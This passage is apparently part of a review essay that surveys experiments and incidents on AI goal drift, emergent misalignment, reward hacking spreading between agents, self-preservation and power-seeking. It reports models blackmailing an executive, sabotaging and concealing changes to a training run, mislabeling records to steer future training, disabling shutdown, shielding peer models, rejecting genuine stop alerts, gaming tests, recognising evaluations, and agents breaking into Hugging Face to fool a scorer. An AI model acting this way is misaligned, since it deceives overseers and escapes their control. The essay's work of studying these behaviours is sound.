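A variant of the stock-trading experiment tests whether a means can become an end, as keys did for the agent in the maze. Arike and colleagues use the term *intrinsification* for this failure, in which an AI adopts an instrumental goal, such as making money or gaining power, as a permanent one. They told models that their final goal was to cut emissions but that they should first pursue profit, for instance until the fund's assets passed $5 billion. The models had to detect when they reached the target and then switch back to cutting emissions.

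In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Longer profit phases generally led to more drift. Models were more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy new ones they should have avoided.

Menon and colleagues swapped the two goals, so that models first cut emissions and then had to return to profit. The newer models consistently recognised when to switch, and most drifted little over the next ten quarters, with Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the main exceptions. When models instead continued a record in which GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters cutting emissions, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift. The others put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited.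 An agent that had come to value low emissions for their own sake would presumably have kept buying those stocks, so this looks more like an incomplete switch back to profit than a new final goal.

Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of drift by altering the record of the first phase. In one test they replaced it with one fragment of text, repeated to the same length. Drift mostly fell well below its usual level, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. In another test they replaced the model's own past messages with random strings. Drift rose with the number of strings, because the models tended to continue the nonsense. The researchers treat this as suggestive evidence that models drift by imitating their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. Also, a model that writes gibberish gets the highest drift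 score even if it has not adopted a rival goal.

Some evidence supports the opposite conclusion. In runs that combined the switch with hostile emails, the researchers asked each model at the end what its goal was. GPT-4o mini named a goal close to the wrong one in a large majority of runs. It may have adopted that goal, or it may have inferred from its own record what it must have been trying to do.

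Imitation can also make a model hard to redirect. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This resembles goal-content integrity, an agent's reason to protect its present goals, but the researchers could not tell whether the models had deliberately ignored the change or failed to notice it. The version of Claude that reasoned first usually switched, as one would expect if the other models had overlooked the change.

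### Drift through self-modification

In the stock-trading simulation, the model's weights and tools stayed the same and only the text in its context changed. An agent that modifies itself can make a shift in its behavior last. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) define *misevolution* as self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. They tested four things an agent might change: its weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows and how it combines their results).

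| What the agent changed | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe replies to harmful requests, in one model that trained itself | Fell to 59.5% |
| Memory | Refusals to write harmful code | Fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools it wrote | Unsafe outcomes when it created and reused a tool | 65.5% on average across eight models |
| Tools it found online | Refusals of software with hidden malicious code | 7.3% for the best of six models |
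| Workflow | Refusals to write harmful code | Fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

The result for weights comes from a model that set itself coding problems and trained on its attempts to solve them. Its safety declined gradually during training, even though the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised the share of safe replies to only 62.75%, still below its starting level. This is the clearest case here of a fault that nobody put into the training data.

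In the memory test, an agent built on the large coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software repairs three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. When given those notes, the model refused far fewer requests for harmful code. Telling it to treat the notes as references rather than rules brought its refusal rate back up to 66.9%.

Memory could also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it associated refunds with good ratings, and its unsafe behaviour had increased sharply. In a simulated medical case, an agent whose notes linked reassurance to satisfied patients told a gunshot victim to take deep breaths.

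The workflow result came from a design that looked harmless. A program had searched for the arrangement of steps that solved the most coding problems, and the best arrangement made three attempts and merged them into one answer. When the request was harmful, the merging step tended to favor the most detailed attempt, which was often the most dangerous.

The results for tools are weaker evidence of drift. They show that agents write careless software and trust strangers' code, but an agent that had never modified itself might do the same. *SEABench* makes the related criticism of this work that an overall decline in safety does not show that a particular change an agent made to itself caused a particular failure.

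SEABench therefore pairs each self-modifying agent with a copy that performs the same tasks but cannot change itself. The agents act as personal assistants for a fictional user whose email, calendar, health records and finances fill 89 files. The self-modifying agents cannot change their weights, but they can revise their standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. Each of the 48 task sequences combines one of these three components with one of four areas of life and one of four kinds of harm. In the first half of a sequence, the agent can learn from ordinary requests and feedback. In the second half, the experimenters freeze it and check whether what it learned causes harm in a new setting.

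The experiment used Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The self-modifying agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins, so the changes were useful. But the self-modifying agents also failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the twins failed none.

SEABench searches for failures, so these figures don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. It starts with tests that the twin passes, then rewrites each task up to five times to find a version that the self-modifying agent fails and the twin passes. This selection largely explains the twins' perfect record, and the 43.9% measures how often the search succeeded.

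A fairer comparison counts every version of the tasks that the search tried, including the discarded ones. Across all versions, the self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the twins 833 (24%). Self-modification made failures about a third more common, but most of the failure rate was present without it. Even this comparison may overstate the difference, since the search favoured tasks on which the two would differ.

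Changes to tools led to failures most often, in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for standing instructions and 37% for memory. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only if asked to, so later tasks leaked them by default. A monitor that read Kimi K2.5's written reasoning caught 71% of harmful outputs overall (56 of 79) but only 55% of those that came from tools, because the reasoning could look harmless even when the tool's code was at fault.

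### Narrow training with broad effects

Self-modification can gradually erode good behaviour. Training a model on a small amount of bad material can change its behaviour on subjects unrelated to that material, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered this effect when they trained GPT-4o further on only code with security holes. In reply to unrelated questions, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

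*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B, a model with public weights, on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that how well a model answered after narrow training varied from question to question. The model's internal activity on a question before that training helped predict how well it would answer afterwards, which suggests that the misalignment builds partly on tendencies the model already had.

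Domingues and colleagues argue that earlier studies measured emergent misalignment crudely. Many used fewer than about fifty questions and had an AI judge give one overall score, which might not separate bad conduct from damaged ability. Their own study used 3,202 test items on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans. They trained eight models on thirteen harmful data sets and left out test questions on the same subject as the training. For twelve of the data sets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers. The comparison models showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers caused it, not the extra training. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways.

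In most of these experiments, researchers chose harmful material on purpose, so the results show what bad data does but not how often a company would train on it by accident. Reward hacking is a more realistic route to misalignment, since it can arise in ordinary training. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared models that had learned to reward hack on coding tasks with models that had not. Reward hacking led to some other kinds of misaligned behaviour, and tests for deception gave what the paper calls suggestive evidence of an early warning.

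### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another, without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents that could not finish to stop and explain why.

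Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the opening round, 33% of team members cheated, although the record was still empty and gave them no example of cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of the lone agents who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty record without the sentence.

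Vaid considers whether agents treat the label as permission or the record simply gives them a method that works, and both appear to play a part. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label mattered. But many agents copied even without approval. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats still cheated.

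To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid linked agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried a label. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. When honest agents gave warnings, the final share was only 12%. In team experiments, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

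The tendency to cheat did not last long. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem obeyed the rule. This would be expected if the cheating came from the text in front of the agents rather than from a lasting change in their goals. Vaid leaves open whether cheats that enter a shared memory or a training set would have a more lasting effect.

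Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

That ranking depends on the set-up. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first trained small models with a test program that the models could fool. The models learned to fool it, and instructions against cheating delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. The researchers then gave other models ten submissions from one of these models as references. Claude Opus 4.7 produced similar cheats in 85% of its own submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. Low copying may reflect good training, but Hu and colleagues point out that some models may be unable to carry out the trick.

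In their experiments, each new agent working on a hard problem used the previous agent's code as a reference, and in several chains the cheats persisted after the original cheater had left. In one chain the cheats became more common, and the comments justifying them became more persuasive. Vaid's fresh agents, which received notes rather than working code, mostly stopped cheating. A company whose AI systems build on one another's software may need to check the code they share more closely than the messages they exchange.

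### Whether any shift was towards power

The experiments support a modest form of the first step in the argument about self-developed AI. A model that trains on its own harmless coding problems can become less safe, and an agent's useful notes can weaken its refusals, although nobody wants either result. However, most of the shifts led to carelessness or cheating, such as leaking private details, inventing facts, giving away refunds or gaming a test.

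A few experiments suggest that training a model on a narrow task can lead it to seek power. Domingues and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas models trained on wrong advice tend to give harmful recommendations. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, a forum essay, describes a 2025 experiment by Taylor, Chua and colleagues in which models learned to reward hack on harmless tasks such as writing poetry. Some of these models later produced fantasies about establishing a dictatorship.

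A fantasy about dictatorship is weak evidence of a lasting desire for power. A model that writes one may be imitating a villain from fiction, and it has not had to choose between power and another goal. It is also unclear how common such answers are. The eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues measured include hostility to humans but not power-seeking.

The lack of power-seeking in the other experiments is also weak evidence, because their designs gave agents little opportunity for it. The simulated fund managers could trade stocks and look up data, but they could not gain authority over their employer or prevent anyone from replacing them. Vaid's programmers could pass a test dishonestly but had nothing else to gain.

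An AI can also become harder to control without wanting power. One of the four harms in SEABench is the erosion of guardrails, in which an agent treats a lesson about urgency or completeness as permission to skip a confirmation or an authorisation. The agent then acts with more authority than its user gave it.

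## Experiments on whether AI models seek power

Researchers test the second step of the argument by giving models a chance to gain or keep power, which the drift experiments mostly lacked. Published rates of power-seeking and self-preservation range from 0% to 99%, and much of that spread depends on how directly the experimenters present the choice to the model. Models rarely take extra power when they could do so during routine work, but many resist when they learn that someone plans to replace them.

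### Extra power within reach of an ordinary task

Alexander Pan and colleagues built an early large test, MACHIAVELLI, in 2023. It consists of 134 text adventure games in which the player reads a scene and picks what to do next. The team used a language model to label the scenes for lies, harm to others and gains in power. Agents they trained only to score points sought more power and behaved less ethically than an agent that chose actions at random. Instructions to behave morally reduced the harm language models did, but usually also lowered their scores.

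The games' writers decided which choices earned points, and their plots often rewarded ruthlessness. MACHIAVELLI therefore shows that training can teach a model to seek power if doing so earns rewards. It is weaker evidence about how a model would behave in ordinary work, where extra power earns it no points.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested models on work of that kind. They used Pan and colleagues' definition, under which an AI system seeks power if it tries to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what its task requires. Each of seven models administered a Linux computer and worked through ten tasks in a row, such as creating an account that lets an auditor read the system's logs. While doing this, a model could also give itself permanent administrator rights that nobody had asked for.

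An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks (1.8%) as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 5.6% may be too high, because Gemini 2.5 Pro often started the next task in the queue without being asked and guessed what it involved. Azarm and colleagues attributed some of this to hallucination. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, they also told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and ignore signals to stop, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs.

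Some models also read a threat to terminate them if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests. The judge flagged 1% of tasks when the prompt contained only this threat, compared with 2% when it contained neither the threat nor a warning about cheating, although the argument from instrumental convergence suggests that the threat should make power-seeking more common. These rates correspond to 7 and 14 tasks out of 700, so the difference may be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by going back to repair tasks it had failed and stating openly that it wanted to get above 70%. Trying to stay in service by doing the job better is harmless unless the agent starts to cheat.

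Models were much less compliant when someone tried to stop them. Mid-run, the researchers sent a security alert, with the correct verification code, telling the model to stop work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Both models questioned whether the alert was genuine, and Opus reasoned that an attacker could have copied the code. Azarm and colleagues recorded these refusals separately and did not count them as power-seeking. A cautious human administrator might have had the same doubts, but the refusals would still have obstructed anyone who urgently needed to stop the model.

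Each task was also limited to 25 exchanges with the computer, which left little room for a plan to gain power first and use it later. Models sought power in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 exchanges, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. This trend does not show that they had begun to plan, because longer attempts also gave them more time to get confused.

### When a model learns that it will be replaced

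The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several companies. Each model handled email for a fictional firm and learned from the messages that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down that day. The researchers had removed gentler ways for the model to protect its goal. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

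Many of the models justified their conduct as a means to their assigned goals. In one variant, a model assigned to serve American interests wrote that it had to act because being decommissioned would end its ability to serve them. Instructions forbidding such conduct made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

Anthropic has since retrained its models. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this test, according to The Next Web (2026). That is an improvement, but a low score does not always mean that a model behaves well in other situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on artificial scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which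 Anthropic had trained by broader methods.

It is harder to train a model to pass a test that covers many different situations. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) put 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself. The agent may have to accept deletion, pass its work to a successor, report its own fault or give up access. It counts as self-preserving if the person needs it to be shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained and it prevents, delays or reverses that change. Two AI judges rated each agent's behavior, and the log of its actions was checked against fixed rules.

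Agents preserved themselves in 26.4% of episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from the same company. In 70% of the self-preservation cases, the person did not get the outcome they needed. In 43% of these cases, the agent seemed to comply but never took the step it had promised to take or claimed to have taken.

For 12 of the scenarios, Zhang and colleagues also wrote eight milder versions, each easing one source of pressure. When the agent faced a restriction instead of deletion, self-preservation blocked the needed outcome in 12% of episodes, down from 24%. This was also the only change that made agents cite their own fate as a reason less often. Four other changes made them cite their task less often. Current models therefore show both kinds of reason, and different pressures affect each.

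The agents resisted most when asked to give up access or computing power, showing self-preservation in 69% of those episodes. This is the closest these experiments come to Bostrom's resource acquisition, although the agents were keeping resources they already had, not acquiring new ones.

The overall rate of 26.4% doesn't estimate how often agents resist in ordinary use, because the scenarios are designed to provoke self-preservation and the definition is broad. For example, an agent that hands the decision back to the person who delegated it counts as stalling, although many users would welcome that. The rate is still informative when compared with SysAdmin, where nobody asked the model to decide its own future and the judges found self-preservation in about 0.3% of tasks.

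Another way to detect a bias is to give a model the same facts in two opposing roles. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model advises on a software upgrade, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement, with identical performance figures. A model shows the bias if it recommends itself in both roles. The bias was strongest when the upgrade improved performance by less than 2%, where either choice is easy to defend. Disagreement about the facts can't explain this result, but role-play could, because a model assigned to speak for one system may argue for it simply because the role seems to require it.

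### Influence over other models and over training

An AI that helps build AI will often have to judge other models, and some experiments test whether it judges them honestly. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* covers eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In scenarios set at a fictional company, OpenBrain, one model had to evaluate another (Fortune, 2026). The researchers told it only about its past dealings with the other model and never asked it to protect that model. All eight models sometimes protected the other model anyway, for example by giving false information or disabling its shutdown. In some conditions the rate reached 99%.

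Models also protected themselves more when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in only 1% of trials when it was alone, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Instrumental convergence does not easily explain this behaviour, because protecting another model did nothing for the assigned task, and some models protected peers they had recognised as uncooperative. Loyalty or sympathy learned from human writing would explain it better. Whatever the cause, the result supports Carlsmith's concern that AI systems might side with the systems they are supposed to monitor.

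*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a company's own research, the setting that matters most for self-developed AI. In one scenario, the model was the main agent on a fictional alignment project. It had objected that the next training run would remove a model's ability to describe its own inner states, and the project leader had overruled it. Each of twelve models went through the scenario 20 times.

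Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training run in 19 of its 20 attempts and hid what it had done in 11 of those 19. In one case, it reported a successful run and admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 total attempts. Most of those ten sometimes blocked or changed the run without permission but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 attempts and Grok 4.3 in 3. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates because they had searched for scenarios that produce failures, partly by testing against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

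A simpler experiment by the same team isolates the motive better. The researchers showed a model 18 records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance, and asked it to label whether the Claude model had complied. The correct label was always that it had not. In the standard version, the prompt added that records with this label would be used to train future models not to behave that way. Labeling honestly would therefore help train away refusals that the judging model might approve of.

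| What the prompt told the judge | Wrong labels by Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| An honest label would train the refusal away | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| An honest label would not train the refusal away, but a false one would | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The records and the correct answers were the same in both rows, so the change in the stated consequence caused the difference. A more exact definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's rate in the standard version from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give a label. But under the original definition, some Claude models still gave wrong labels even when the researchers explicitly offered the option to decline, in up to 26.7% of calls for Sonnet 4.6.

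Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels, between about 1% and 14% in the standard version. The researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so this doesn't show that these models would be honest about matters closer to their own training.

Many people would share the judges' objection to mass surveillance, but the judges used a clerical task to influence what future models would learn, which was the company's decision. Their behavior resembles goal-content integrity, extended from an agent's own goals to those of its successors. It is also a small example of how an AI could gain influence over its makers without planning to take power.

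### Simulated governments and armies

None of these tests involved a state, but researchers have also put language models in charge of simulated countries, mainly to learn whether the models would escalate a conflict. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of one model lead eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each copy could choose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers repeated the simulation with five models and three starting scenarios: a calm one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

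All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and often entered arms races. In rare cases, a model launched nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had only been pretrained, was the most erratic.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each leader announced what it intended to do before acting, and could bluff by doing something else. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more readily in games with a deadline.

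These results should not count as power-seeking by AI, because the experimenters told each model to lead a country in a crisis, and any power it gained belonged to that country. Seeking power in an assigned role does not show that a model would seek it outside that role. The models may also have imitated the strategic literature and thrillers in their training text, where nuclear crises rarely end in compromise.

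A simulation could test whether a model seeks power for its state or for itself by making the two conflict. For instance, a president might order the model to return command of the armed forces to human officers during the crisis. A model that plays its part faithfully would obey, even if its country then did worse. Neither wargame could show the difference, because in both the model was itself the leader and had no human superior to disobey. The change in GPT-5.2's play fits one prediction of the earlier calculation, that an agent with little time left has more reason to gamble. But the model was gambling with its country's position in the game, not its own survival.

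### A goal, a role or a misunderstanding

Much of the debate is about why models resist shutdown. If a model is strongly motivated to avoid shutdown, clearer orders to accept it should make little difference. If the model is unsure which of two instructions takes priority, clearer orders should end the resistance. If it is playing a character from fiction, its behaviour should change with the character.

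The argument about misunderstanding began with an experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve mathematics problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would shut it down. According to the summary in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. When the instructions told models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

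In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind rebuilt the experiment, varied the wording, and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure.

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
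| Complying has priority over the mathematics task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had finished the task | 100% |

The fourth row is the most direct test of a wish to survive, because the model stood to lose everything. It still complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting under the clearer wording. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that models in this experiment resisted because their instructions conflicted and they were trying to finish their task. They accept that models might still have a mild preference for survival that was too weak to measure here.

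In the comments on the DeepMind post, a critic replied that this explanation describes instrumental convergence and does not refute it, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its mathematics is reasoning just as the theory predicts. The critic added that an explicit order can override that reasoning in one case, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. The DeepMind side answered that the source of the goal matters. If a model takes its goal from its instructions, people can add a rule that accepting shutdown always comes first, which they could not do if the model had a lasting goal of its own.

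Both sides agree on most of the facts, and the DeepMind reading explains this experiment better. It explains the blackmail test less well. In one version of that test, Anthropic gave models no goal, and the replacement model was to have the same aims as the old one. The models therefore didn't need to resist replacement to finish a task, but most still blackmailed the executive. In explaining why, some said they distrusted the description of the new model, some argued that they had served the company well, and some simply asserted that self-preservation was critical.

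Kutasov and colleagues favoured an explanation close to role-play for such behaviour. Safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, without tools or emails to act on. When a prompt described an AI about to be shut down and an executive with a secret, a model apparently continued it as if it were the opening of a dramatic story. To test this, the researchers changed the AI's name in a related scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse under other names than under its own, as though it were no longer playing the character its developers had trained.

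Anthropic's researchers also gave a model further training on documents about Claude's principles and fiction about AI systems that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate comparison, training on examples in which the AI declined to misbehave lowered the average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed drive to survive, which training on new text should not remove so easily. But they come from Anthropic's own models and methods, and the researchers do not fully understand why the training works.

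A model that is only playing a rebellious AI can do as much damage as one that wants power, once it has real tools such as control of a network. The difference matters more for predicting how a model will behave. A model playing a part should behave badly when its surroundings resemble fiction, but it is unlikely to have the patience to follow a plan through months of dull office work, and gaining control of a government requires that patience.

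The strongest evidence that models pursue goals comes from the experiment with training labels, in which their answers changed with the stated consequences. Clearer definitions reduced the number of wrong labels but did not eliminate them, and the models had no rebellious character to imitate. But they were trying to preserve a kind of refusal they approved of. So far, models have shown more sign of acting on values than of wanting power for its own sake.

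Outside assessments of these experiments are cautious. Thorstad argues that the Palisade experiment is poor evidence about catastrophic risk because it used a single task in which nobody could be seriously harmed, and because most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from one model. SurvAIval partly answers this, since it found resistance in many situations and in models from several developers. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rate the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the behaviour but has serious flaws. None of the studies scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use.

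### Models that suspect a test

Many models can tell when they are being tested, which is a further problem for all of these experiments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Researchers often set aside the runs in which a model voices suspicion and treat the rest as sincere. At these rates, the model would still have recognised the test in most of the runs they keep.

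A model that suspects it is being tested can look safer than it is. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 said whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it called the situation real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it called it a test. This comparison alone cannot show that the model's belief caused the difference, since the model may have described the situation in whatever way suited what it was about to do. Experiments that alter the model's awareness of being tested provide stronger evidence. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models engaged in more covert harmful behaviour when researchers removed this awareness, and less when researchers added to it.

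A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look more dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve. This possibility came up in 89% of the runs where the model had advance warning and still failed to comply at once. Of the models in the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro most often said it might be in a test and most often acted in secret. But it secretly sabotaged the run in 7 of the 12 attempts where it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the 8 where it did not, so suspicion does not obviously explain the sabotage.

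Researchers therefore cannot correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested by raising or lowering every measured rate by a fixed amount. This problem is greatest when testing whether a model would seek control over governments or militaries. Nobody can safely give a model a real chance to seize a ministry, so testers would have to build a fake scenario convincing enough to fool it, and models are getting better at recognizing such scenarios.

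## Incidents in which AI agents went beyond their tasks

Recorded incidents don't have one weakness of the experiments on power-seeking, which were designed to provoke a particular kind of misbehaviour. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and then into some of OpenAI's own. OpenAI and outside investigators have since studied the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked, so the incident can be used to test both steps of the argument.

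### The task and the attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it ran them without some of the safeguards it applies to its public products. The benchmark it used, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Retrieving the flag proves that the agent broke in. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and described as highly persistent. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

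Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for ideas where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

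On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face accounts and shared them. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 agents in all joined the attack. By 12 July they had administrator access to several of its clusters (groups of linked computers). Many agents stopped running at the same moment early that morning, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

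That day, agents turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm the same day. The known damage was limited. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

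### What the agents were after

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They did not need to steal answers, because within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held back from using this method because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) recalls assuming before the investigation that the agents were stealing answers, which was the obvious explanation.

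The agents were wrong about the scorer, and their attack did not raise their scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks days earlier by submitting it.

Wijk and colleagues studied motives more closely by having an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
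|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other attempts, in private data | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The model also labeled each agent's main reason as the scorer for about 60% of agents, and as solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, so small differences between the rows mean little.

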